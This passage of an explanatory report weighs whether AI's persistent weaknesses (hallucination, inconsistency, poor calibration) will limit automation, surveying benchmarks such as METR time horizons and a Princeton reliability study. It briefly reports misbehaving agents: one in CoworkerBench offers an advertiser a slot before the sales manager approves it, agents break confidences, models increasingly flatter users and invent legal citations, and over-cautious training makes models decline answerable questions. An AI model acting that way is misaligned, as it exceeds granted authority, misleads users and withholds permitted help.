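# Whether AI's Most Persistent Weaknesses Will Hold Back Automation

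## The forecasting question and the measures it relies on

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write a reply to whatever a user types. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's database, to work through many steps toward a goal. By late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The same systems still state falsehoods as fact and botch work they did correctly the day before. Anyone forecasting how much human work AI will take over, and when, has to decide how much those failures matter.

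Current AI models have reached gold-medal level at the world finals of a university programming contest and have helped produce machine-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, but they still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) gave 18 models 544 such questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants. When the team required a right answer on four tries at every question in a group, sixteen answers in all, the same five models averaged 85.8%. The team kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, so they are not typical of easy questions. Human raters with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original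 questions right.

AI models also still invent facts. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate of false answers, 4.2%, among models that got at least 45% of the questions right on a factual test by the firm Artificial Analysis. By June 2026 a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases involving AI-invented citations, up from roughly 200 a year earlier.

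### The basic terms

A *persistent weakness* is a failing that developers and researchers have worked on heavily for years without eliminating it. Many well-known failings do not qualify. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", for example, but now they almost always get it right. Owen Queen of Stanford and a colleague took 50 widely cited quirks of language models, described in papers from late 2022 to late 2025, and ran the original prompts on twenty newer models. Nearly half of the quirks had practically vanished, after about 16 months on average, according to Vladimir Gubailovsky (Губайловский), in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. The newest models also hardly ever invented references, but three flaws, including flattering the user, had grown worse. The finding about references seems to conflict with the court tally, but the number of cases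 can rise while the rate per answer falls if use of the tools grows enough.

A *bottleneck* is a step whose failure or slowness limits the output of a whole job or research process, however good the other steps are. A law office may use AI to draft a brief in ten minutes, but if an associate has to look up every citation by hand before filing, the office can file briefs only as fast as the associate can check the citations.

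*Capability* is what a system can do at least some of the time. An airline's booking agent that has moved one passenger to a new flight, following the fare rules, has shown that it is capable of rebooking. The figure usually published is the average success rate over single attempts, and *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) equates capability with that rate. Kelly and colleagues use a more generous measure for what they call a model's ceiling, which is the chance of at least one success in several tries.

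*Reliability* is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system does what it can do, and how bad its failures are. For the booking agent, this means how well it handles the next thousand passengers, including those who word their requests oddly. The definition follows *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which drew the four parts from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. A consistent agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. A robust agent copes when a tool breaks or when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". A predictable agent's stated confidence tracks its actual success, so users know when to check its work. Severity is measured separately because an average failure rate counts a badly formatted reply and a deleted database equally. A system can be capable but unreliable,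 or reliable but very limited, like a pocket calculator.

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Some researchers use the word more widely, for any output without a basis in the training data or the prompt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, mention lawyers who paid a $5,000 fine for submitting hallucinated cases that they had believed to be real.

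A model *abstains* when it is unsure and declines to answer or hands the case to a person. It should have replied "I don't know" to the birthday question, for example, and a bank's chatbot abstains when it passes a disputed charge to a clerk. But a model that always replies "I don't know" is useless even though it never errs, as Kalai and colleagues point out. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that gives a model some reward for admitting ignorance. Raising that reward can reduce correct answers as well as false ones, but a moderate reward cut false answers considerably without much loss elsewhere, particularly in larger models.

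### Evidence that developers tried

Calling a weakness persistent implies that someone has tried to fix it. Attempts to fix hallucination have been on the public record since at least January 2022, when OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) named truthfulness as a key motivation for training models on human feedback. The resulting models still made up facts, but less often. When ChatGPT launched that November, OpenAI (2022) listed plausible but wrong answers among its limitations and wrote, "Fixing this issue is challenging". One reason it gave was that training a model to be more cautious makes it decline questions it could have answered. It also listed inconsistency, since ChatGPT could give different results when a user repeated or slightly rephrased a prompt.

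In March 2023 Fortune (2023) quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, on how the company had reduced hallucinations in its new model GPT-4: "We just teach it not to hallucinate." A few weeks later *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) described factual accuracy as a significant focus for OpenAI and many other developers, and reported that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than its predecessor to produce factual content. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, wrote that hallucinations still persisted despite extensive work.

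Efforts to make agents reliable are more recent. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, June 2024) noted growing excitement about agents as a route to automation, argued that real deployment would demand consistent behavior across millions of interactions, and introduced a customer-service test to measure that consistency. Hallucination has therefore persisted through nearly five years of declared effort, while declared work on making agents reliable on long tasks goes back about two and a half years. Although such statements indicate priorities rather than spending, and most come from one company, they show that people were trying to fix these problems.

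### Three questions that run together

Arguments about these weaknesses often conflate three questions: whether a weakness will last, whether it will limit automation if it does, and by what date the answer to either will change.

Programming shows how the answers can differ. Coding assistants spread widely while they were still unreliable, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to human review of the code before it takes effect. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks, fails unpredictably on the rest, and never becomes more reliable. The weakness persists, but it may hardly limit use by a programmer who reads every change. If the agent runs a refund desk unsupervised at night, one customer in ten gets the wrong outcome, and the firm will probably keep its staff.

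The date of automation is a separate question. The refund desk could be automated next year with the same faulty agent if someone builds a cheap check that catches most wrong refunds. It could also stay unchanged for years after a much better agent appears. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts about what stands between current systems and the automation of most cognitive work. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* lists reliability and long tasks among eight limitations. It also warns that systems with the necessary abilities may exist long before automation is widespread, because adoption lags. A prediction that models will still hallucinate in 2030 therefore does not establish what employment will look like that year.

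### At least once, or every time

Two measures with confusingly similar names capture much of the difference between capability and reliability. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. *pass^k*, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k.

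Take an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and give it four attempts. All four fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, so at least one succeeds 99.8% of the time. All four succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, which is about 41%. Both figures describe the same agent. Higher success rates narrow the gap, but repetition opens it again:

| Success per attempt | At least 1 of 4 succeeds | All 4 succeed | All 16 succeed |
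|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.8% | 41% | 3% |
| 95% | over 99.99% | 81% | 44% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 96% | 85% |

Which measure matters depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. They can be for a *verifiable task*, one whose result a computer can check quickly and automatically. For example, a programmer can generate four versions of a function, run the tests and keep one that passes, so pass@k is the relevant measure. A customer-service agent gets only one attempt per customer, so its failures reach the customer.

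Researchers estimate pass^k and pass@k from repeated runs. If an agent succeeds on c of n runs, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times. If a model fails one of the six runs on a question, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs are all correct, so its pass^4 on that question is 33%, while its pass@4 is still 100%.

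The formulas with p assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts often aren't. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when attempts share some hidden condition, pass^k is at least as high as p^k and usually higher. In an extreme case, an agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the other 20% has a pass^4 of 80% when averaged over the tasks, and the same pass@4. Yao and colleagues found a milder version in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt. If attempts were independent, it would have had a 2% chance of succeeding in all eight attempts, but the measured figure was about 25%.

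This matters to a forecaster because a firm can find failures that recur on the same task every time through testing and then route that task to a person, but random failures are harder to catch this way. Kelly and colleagues found both kinds, and averaged over their 18 models, each accounted for roughly half of the shortfall from perfect consistency. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was an exception. It scored 97.8% on single tries and 97.5% on getting all four tries right, so it was wrong on nearly the same few questions every time.

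### What a time horizon means

The other dominant measure in this debate is the *time horizon*, the length of task at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. The research organization METR publishes the best-known figures. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to complete over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

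The two hours in a two-hour horizon measure how long tasks take people, not how long the agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem.

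An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that AI can do every job with an eight-hour day, and it does not measure the share of jobs AI could take over. METR's professionals are skilled but new to each task, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to those of an employee who has worked with the code for years. The tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score. Horizons in other fields can differ greatly from those in software.

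Even within software, a 50% horizon doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts at a randomly chosen task from the whole group would be about 35%, compared with 6% for an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task.

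A firm planning unattended work would want to know the horizon at 99% success or higher. METR does not publish one, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which track each other closely. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured it. METR also warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so the horizons of the strongest agents are now uncertain too.

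### The competing views

Forecasters can accept all of these measures and still disagree about what to expect. One view is that the weaknesses will last and keep limiting how much work AI takes over. Another is that they will disappear as models improve, perhaps suddenly. A third is that they may well last, but people and software around the models can catch or contain enough errors for automation to go ahead.

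## The view that these weaknesses will keep limiting automation

People who expect the weaknesses to last usually accept that AI can do impressive things, but they doubt that it can get ordinary tasks right every time, and they think firms won't hand over whole jobs until it can. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* quotes a 2023 interview in which Ilya Sutskever made a similar point. He said that his Tesla looked as if it could do everything but still had a long way to go on reliability, and that optimists who work on a technology tend to underestimate how long that takes.

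The June 2026 essay *AI's Reliability Gap* makes the argument more fully. It asks why anyone should expect AI to automate white-collar work soon, when AI has been unreliable from the start and has stayed so while the computing power behind it grew about 10,000-fold.

### From survival to difficulty

The argument for this view is that developers have spent great effort on these weaknesses, starting with the easy fixes, and the weaknesses remain. A real fix is therefore probably hard to find, and another year of similar effort will probably not find it.

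A calculation with made-up numbers shows how strong the inference can be. Suppose a weakness is equally likely to be easy or hard to fix. Each year of effort has a 50% chance of fixing an easy one and a 10% chance of fixing a hard one, so the chance of a fix in the first year is 30%. An easy weakness survives three years with probability 0.5³, about 13%, and a hard one with probability 0.9³, about 73%. After three years without a fix, the probability that the weakness is hard is therefore 85%, and the chance of a fix in the next year has dropped to about 16%.

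The calculation counts only years in which people worked on the weakness. If they worked on it for just one of the three years, the chance of a fix in the coming year is about 24%, only slightly below the starting estimate. The calculation also assumes that next year's effort will resemble last year's, so it is little help in predicting the effect of a new training method. And it treats a weakness as either present or gone, although hallucination, for example, has become rarer without disappearing. A forecaster who relies on the inference needs evidence that people were trying to improve reliability and that it has hardly changed.

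### Two years of reliability measurements

The main evidence that reliability has hardly changed comes from a study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, who presented the final version at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-4 Turbo among the oldest and GPT-5.5 among the newest.

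The team used two sets of tasks. GAIA, a test for general assistants, has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and combine several steps. In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team kept the remaining 26.

Every agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the team switched off the deliberate randomness in its replies, so that any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences inside the computer. The team also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time and changed the format of the data. After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and a separate language model searched the record for broken rules. From all this the team calculated twelve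 metrics:

| Dimension | Metrics | Progress in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, similar cost | Little |
| Robustness | Tolerance of tool faults, of changed formats, of reworded instructions | Near the maximum for faults and formats; rewording still trips some models |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them | Better calibration; better discrimination on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
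| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule, severity of violations | Fewer violations; severe ones rare |

The formula for outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because an agent that always fails at a task is consistent.

An agent is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help its user decide which results to check.

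The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The team left safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run.

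Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, shows how uneven the progress was. Its most accurate agent succeeds 80.0% of the time and its least accurate 16.7%. The most accurate agent is also far better calibrated, scoring 0.80 against 0.36, which means it has a good idea of how often it fails. But the two agents' discrimination scores are close, at 0.54 and 0.57, and even the most accurate agent has almost no ability to tell which tasks it will fail.

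### How far the Princeton result reaches

The gain in overall reliability looks small partly because of the scale. The agents' overall scores on the dashboard range from 0.69 to 0.87, a modest difference on a scale from 0 to 1. But between the lowest-scoring agent and the highest, the shortfall from a perfect score shrank from 0.31 to 0.13, a factor of 2.4. The error rate fell from 83% to 25% between the same two agents, a factor of 3.3, so reliability improved less than accuracy, but not drastically less. However, roughly three-quarters of the difference in the overall score comes from predictability, and consistency rose only from 0.72 to 0.82.

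The study covers only two benchmarks, one of them with 26 tasks, and one agent setup for each. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the same models could produce quite different results with other software around them, and they plan to test commercial coding agents. The robustness scores may also be too high. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), the five best models solved 92.9% of tasks in clean conditions but only 46.3% once the researchers added realistic hazards. Most of that drop came from tasks that the models could no longer solve on any attempt, so it reflected lost capability more than lost consistency.

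An early version of the Princeton study exaggerated inconsistency because its formula gave a score of zero to any task without five identical outcomes. Four successes out of five therefore scored the same as two or three. Agents could also find GAIA's answers, for example in a file stored beside the task. The team corrected both problems, added newer models and saw the same overall trend. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

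Those two models and Gemini 3.5 Flash were still the newest on the dashboard in late November 2026. It had no results for GPT-6 or Gemini 4, and tests of more recent models have had mixed results. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes 507 business tasks that each model attempted 20 times. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46% of single attempts and had an estimated 12% chance of succeeding on all 20 runs of a task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58% of single attempts and had an estimated 47% chance of succeeding on all 20. Reliability therefore improved more than accuracy, which is the reverse of the Princeton pattern. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long chains of calls to other software, the leading models scored only 1.8 to 3.8 points below their average when they had to succeed on all five attempts, while a small model scored 26.3 points below its average.

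Agents appear less consistent on tasks that depend on other people. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated working day in an organization whose other employees were also language models. In two of three runs, an agent playing a television programming director offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. The best agent completed 84.0% of the 100 tasks at least once in three runs, but only 50.0% in all three. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, so the tasks are harder than average office work. Still, the gap between 84% and 50% is wide for the best agent of late 2026. Together with the Princeton result, these tests suggest that consistency is improving in structured work but much less in open-ended work.

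### Whether anyone was trying

A weakness's persistence suggests that it is hard to fix only if developers have tried to fix it, and the Princeton team's own interpretation of its results weakens this argument. Rabanser and colleagues write that consistency and discrimination are "either harder to optimize or not yet the focus of current training pipelines". *Key Findings*, a page of the Princeton dashboard, leans toward the second explanation and suggests that neither is an explicit target yet. If so, their slow progress is only weak evidence that they are hard to improve. Calibration and rule-following did improve, and the team thinks this is a sign that developers deliberately trained for them, but it cannot confirm this because the companies keep their training methods secret.

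OpenAI declared hallucination a target in 2022 and has worked on it since. The inference that a weakness will persist is therefore much stronger for hallucination than for an agent's tendency to do a task correctly one day and wrongly the next.

### Whether enough capability brings reliability with it

Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can behave very differently, since one may fail on the same tasks every time while the other fails at random. A common objection is that reliability needs no separate attention, because a model that gets everything right is automatically consistent and can be fully confident without being wrong. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but say it matters little in practice, since current models are far from perfect on realistic agent tasks and researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve.

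In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of software engineering in unfamiliar code, two leading coding models differed in how consistently they succeeded. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Someone who can check several attempts and keep the best would prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while someone who gets a single attempt might well prefer GPT-6 Astra.

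But the objection is stronger than the Princeton team allows, because high accuracy guarantees some consistency well before it reaches 100%. An agent with 98% accuracy on single attempts can fail at least once in four attempts on at most 8% of tasks, however its failures are spread, so it gets all four right on at least 92%. At 75% accuracy, the same calculation guarantees nothing. The best agent in *CoworkerBench* succeeded on only 68.2% of single runs, so the Princeton team's answer holds for work like that.

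The argument about harder tests is weaker. Forecasters care about jobs, and a harder benchmark does not make processing invoices harder. If accuracy on invoices rises from 90% to 99.9%, most of the reliability problem in that job goes away, regardless of how models score on the newest test.

Some kinds of reliability may also fail to improve as models become more capable. Barres and colleagues compared their results with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Across models, the index correlated at 0.87 with success on most of the checks in their test, but at only 0.30 with success at keeping confidences. When the models had more time to reason, they failed to do something required 30% less often, but did something forbidden only 10% less often. These results are decent evidence that discretion will not automatically improve with the next model, but weaker evidence that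 a lack of it will block automation. The average agent was about as discreet as the 54 professionals who worked through the same simulated days.

### Why more training may not be enough

*AI's Reliability Gap* tries to explain why the weaknesses should last, starting with computing power. The paper estimates that *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, has grown about tenfold a year since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, or 10,000-fold over four years, though this estimate is very uncertain. Scores on standard tests tend to rise by roughly the same amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. Another gain as large as the last would therefore require another enormous increase in compute, and the author doubts that investors and power grids can supply it.

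The essay attributes much of the progress since late 2024 to a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts many problems, an automatic checker marks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This works well for mathematics and code, whose results a program can check, but much less well for most office work, where no program can mark the result and people disagree about what a good result is. AI companies are building simulated workplaces to train models on such tasks, and the author grants that these could help.

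But firms keep revising their products, rules and software, so an expensive simulated workplace may be out of date before the model trained in it is ready. The author argues that a clever person can learn a new task in hours or days, while a model may need months of training and millions of dollars.

The author supports this with ten benchmarks. In June, the best model on a test of real tax questions got 78% right on a single try, but only 29% right on all five of five tries. The author adds that over the preceding year, models improved less on a test of bank customer support and a test of factual accuracy than on a broad index of AI ability.

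These arguments vary in strength. The benchmark scores are the part most likely to be out of date, since all of them predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, and some were old even in June. A test of scientific summaries, for example, used models such as GPT-5.1. The author also gave great weight to the US government's suspension of access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and expected the suspension to make later models scarce or heavily restricted. By November, outside researchers had tested two later models, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

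The comparison with the broad index is also shaky because points on different tests are not equivalent and the index includes the bank test. The author also accepts that scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Slow progress on a hard test may mean that the steep part of the curve is still to come.

The 10,000-fold figure shows how much effort went into AI in general, not how much went into reliability, so it has the same limitation as the Princeton result. The argument about verifiable tasks is stronger because it gives a reason why effort might fail even when developers direct it at the right problem.

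A model does not always need retraining to take on a new job, because it can read instructions as a new employee would. Each agent in *CoworkerBench* started its day in one of 60 occupations with little more than a folder of standing material for the position. The agents passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work but only 69.7% of those on dealing with other people, where the written material helps less. These results fit the author's view of what is hard about office work, but not the claim that every new task requires months of training.

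The author acknowledges that nobody can predict lasting unreliability "with any real confidence". The essay gives good reasons not to assume that more compute will make AI reliable, but its closing question suggests a stronger conclusion.

### Whether half the time is good enough

Much of the optimism the essay attacks comes from METR's time horizons. In May 2026, METR's graph showed a time horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, and alarmed posts spread on social media. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the figure describes tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. He argued that reliability is the central problem with generative AI and that a graph drawn at 50% success does not address it. METR's time horizons at 80% success are much shorter.

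Marcus also suspects that much of the recent gain came from tools around the models, such as programs that run and check code. Those tools suit software and mathematics, where answers can be formally checked, but may do little to improve reasoning about the physical world or reduce hallucination. His point is similar to the essay's point about verifiable tasks, but it concerns the software around a model rather than its training.

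METR agrees with Marcus about how reliable AI must be to automate work. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) wrote that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI. Some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly where errors have serious consequences and are hard to spot.

Marcus is right that the headline number exaggerates what a firm could leave unattended, but a stricter bar does not by itself show that progress will stop short of it. If horizons at 98% grow as fast as horizons at 50%, the stricter bar delays automation rather than preventing it. Marcus replies that few exponential trends last, and he compares extrapolating this one to expecting a baby that doubled its weight in four months to keep doubling until college. The comparison is a fair warning against extending the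 curve forever, but it gives no indication of when growth will slow.

### Easy questions and poor eyesight

*Humanity's First Exam* seems to support the pessimists even where accuracy is very high, since the best models' near-perfect scores fell to an average of 86% when every answer in a group had to be right. Kelly and colleagues found that about 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, most often misjudging a position or direction, or miscounting.

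Letting the model reason for longer before it answers does little to fix these errors, though it works well elsewhere. When the team raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score for getting whole groups right rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Accuracy at counting was also low in *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception. It ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, even though the stronger models did better on the test as a whole.

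The failures are also hard to anticipate. When one of the twelve best models failed any question in a group of four close variants, it usually had trouble with only one and answered the other three correctly on every try. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A firm that tests an agent on one version of a task may therefore learn little about how it will handle a near copy.

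The 86% warrants caution because the exam is a collection of known blind spots and its standard is severe for people too. If the human raters' mistakes were independent, a person with their success rate of 90.8% would get sixteen questions in a row right only about 21% of the time. The team did not test people that way, so the comparison is rough, but it does not support the idea that the best models are less consistent than people on these questions.

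Newer models also improved quickly on the vision questions, where extra reasoning had not helped. Anthropic released both Claude Fable 5.1 and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, after the team finished writing the exam in late July. Fable 5.1 got every answer right in 30.5% of the vision groups, and Fable 5.2 did so in 62.4%. OpenAI's score rose from 73.9% with GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Both gains were larger than the same models' gains in mathematics. Even the best new model, however, made at least one mistake in about one vision group in ten.

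## The view that these weaknesses will give way, perhaps suddenly

One Anthropic model scored twice as high as its predecessor on the vision questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. People who expect the weaknesses to give way regard such jumps as normal. They think language models fail on tasks beyond a certain length, and that this length keeps growing, so the failure is not a fixed flaw. METR put the 50% time horizon of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, at under ten minutes. By November 2026 the best agents could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. People who hold this view conclude that forecasters should extend the trend, and that anyone who expects it to stop should explain why the next obstacle will hold when earlier ones did not.

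Most of the evidence comes from METR's graph of time horizons. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs," as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

### How METR finds the threshold

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure, using 170 tasks. One of the easiest is picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. One of the hard ones is making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes about eight hours. METR's professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and each task's length is the average time of the successful attempts.

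The curve that the team fitted to each agent's results gives the chance of success p on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the agent's 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 imply a β of about 0.8. An agent with that β succeeds on 64% of tasks half as long as its horizon and on 36% of tasks twice as long, so success falls gradually as tasks pass the horizon.

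On this measure the horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to a little under two hours for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues also read the records of failed runs. In 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed. The later model o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failures. Such loops might have looked like a basic defect of agents in 2023, but they became rare within a couple of model generations. o1 did give up too early more often, in 16 of its failures compared with 8 for GPT-4. By then it was failing on harder tasks, as the optimists would expect.

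### How fast it has moved

METR revised its estimates in January 2026, using 228 tasks, and found that recent growth was faster than the original seven-month doubling time.

| Estimate published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| January 2026 | 2023 onward | 131 days | 7-fold |
| January 2026 | 2024 onward | 89 days | 17-fold |
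| November 2026 | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The new tasks account for some of the acceleration. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper without any new model. But even on the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, so most of the acceleration does not come from the change in tasks.

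Early in 2026 a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, argued that growth would slow, probably in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which companies had been able to expand quickly because it used so little of their computing power at first. Once it took up a sizable share, they could no longer expand it as fast. The argument was sensible, but by late 2026 METR's figures showed no slowdown. In November METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week, and the doubling time was 3.6 months, close to the 3.5 months the forum post had started from.

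Forecasters who extended the trend also underestimated progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast Cotra made that January. Her median guess for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20% chance to anything above about 40. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by early March Cotra, who had since joined METR, thought her forecast was much too conservative. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in May. In November METR reported a horizon of a working week, which is close to the top of her range.

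METR fits an exponential curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. An S-shaped curve would also look exponential at first, but tiny differences in the early data would produce very different estimates of its ceiling. This is a reasonable reply to Marcus's comparison with the growing baby, but for the same reason the graph cannot rule out a ceiling just above the present models.

If there is no such ceiling, AI is close to handling month-long tasks. Kwa and colleagues' simple extrapolation had the horizon reaching one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would reach that length around July 2027. Even if the doubling time returned to seven months, it would do so in early 2028.

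### Freelance projects

A program can score METR's original tasks, so a skeptic may suspect that the trend holds only for work that can be scored this way. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is a good test of that suspicion because it gave agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent succeeds on a project if its result is at least as good as the human professional's.

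In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. That was nearly double the score of two other strong, recent models in the same table, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which each scored about 21%.

If projects vary in difficulty, AI whose ability rises steadily will score very low for a long time, then improve rapidly as its ability reaches the level most projects require. This is the best reason to distrust forecasts based on how badly AI does today. Someone who saw the 2.5% score in late 2025 could easily have missed this and concluded that freelancers had many years before AI could do their work.

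Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short on nearly six projects in ten. The index also measures average success, so it does not show whether the agent would succeed on the same projects again or could tell its good results from its bad ones. A client who inspects every delivery can tolerate that uncertainty, and freelance clients usually do inspect the work. The result is strong evidence about the agent's capability but much weaker evidence about how it would perform unattended.

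### How one repair could release many abilities

The idea that these weaknesses could give way suddenly owes a lot to Ethan Mollick, a management scholar who writes about AI at work. In 2023, Mollick and his co-authors coined the term "jagged frontier" to describe how AI does some hard things very well and some easy things badly. In *The Shape of AI* (2025), an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he argues that a system is only as good as its worst component, so one weak ability can hide how strong the others are.

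His example of a bottleneck is a study in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated a dozen Cochrane reviews, which are thorough surveys of medical evidence. The model screened over 146,000 citations and finished in two days what would traditionally have taken about 12 work-years, more accurately than the human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or write to researchers for unpublished data. Those gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but they meant a person still had to be involved.

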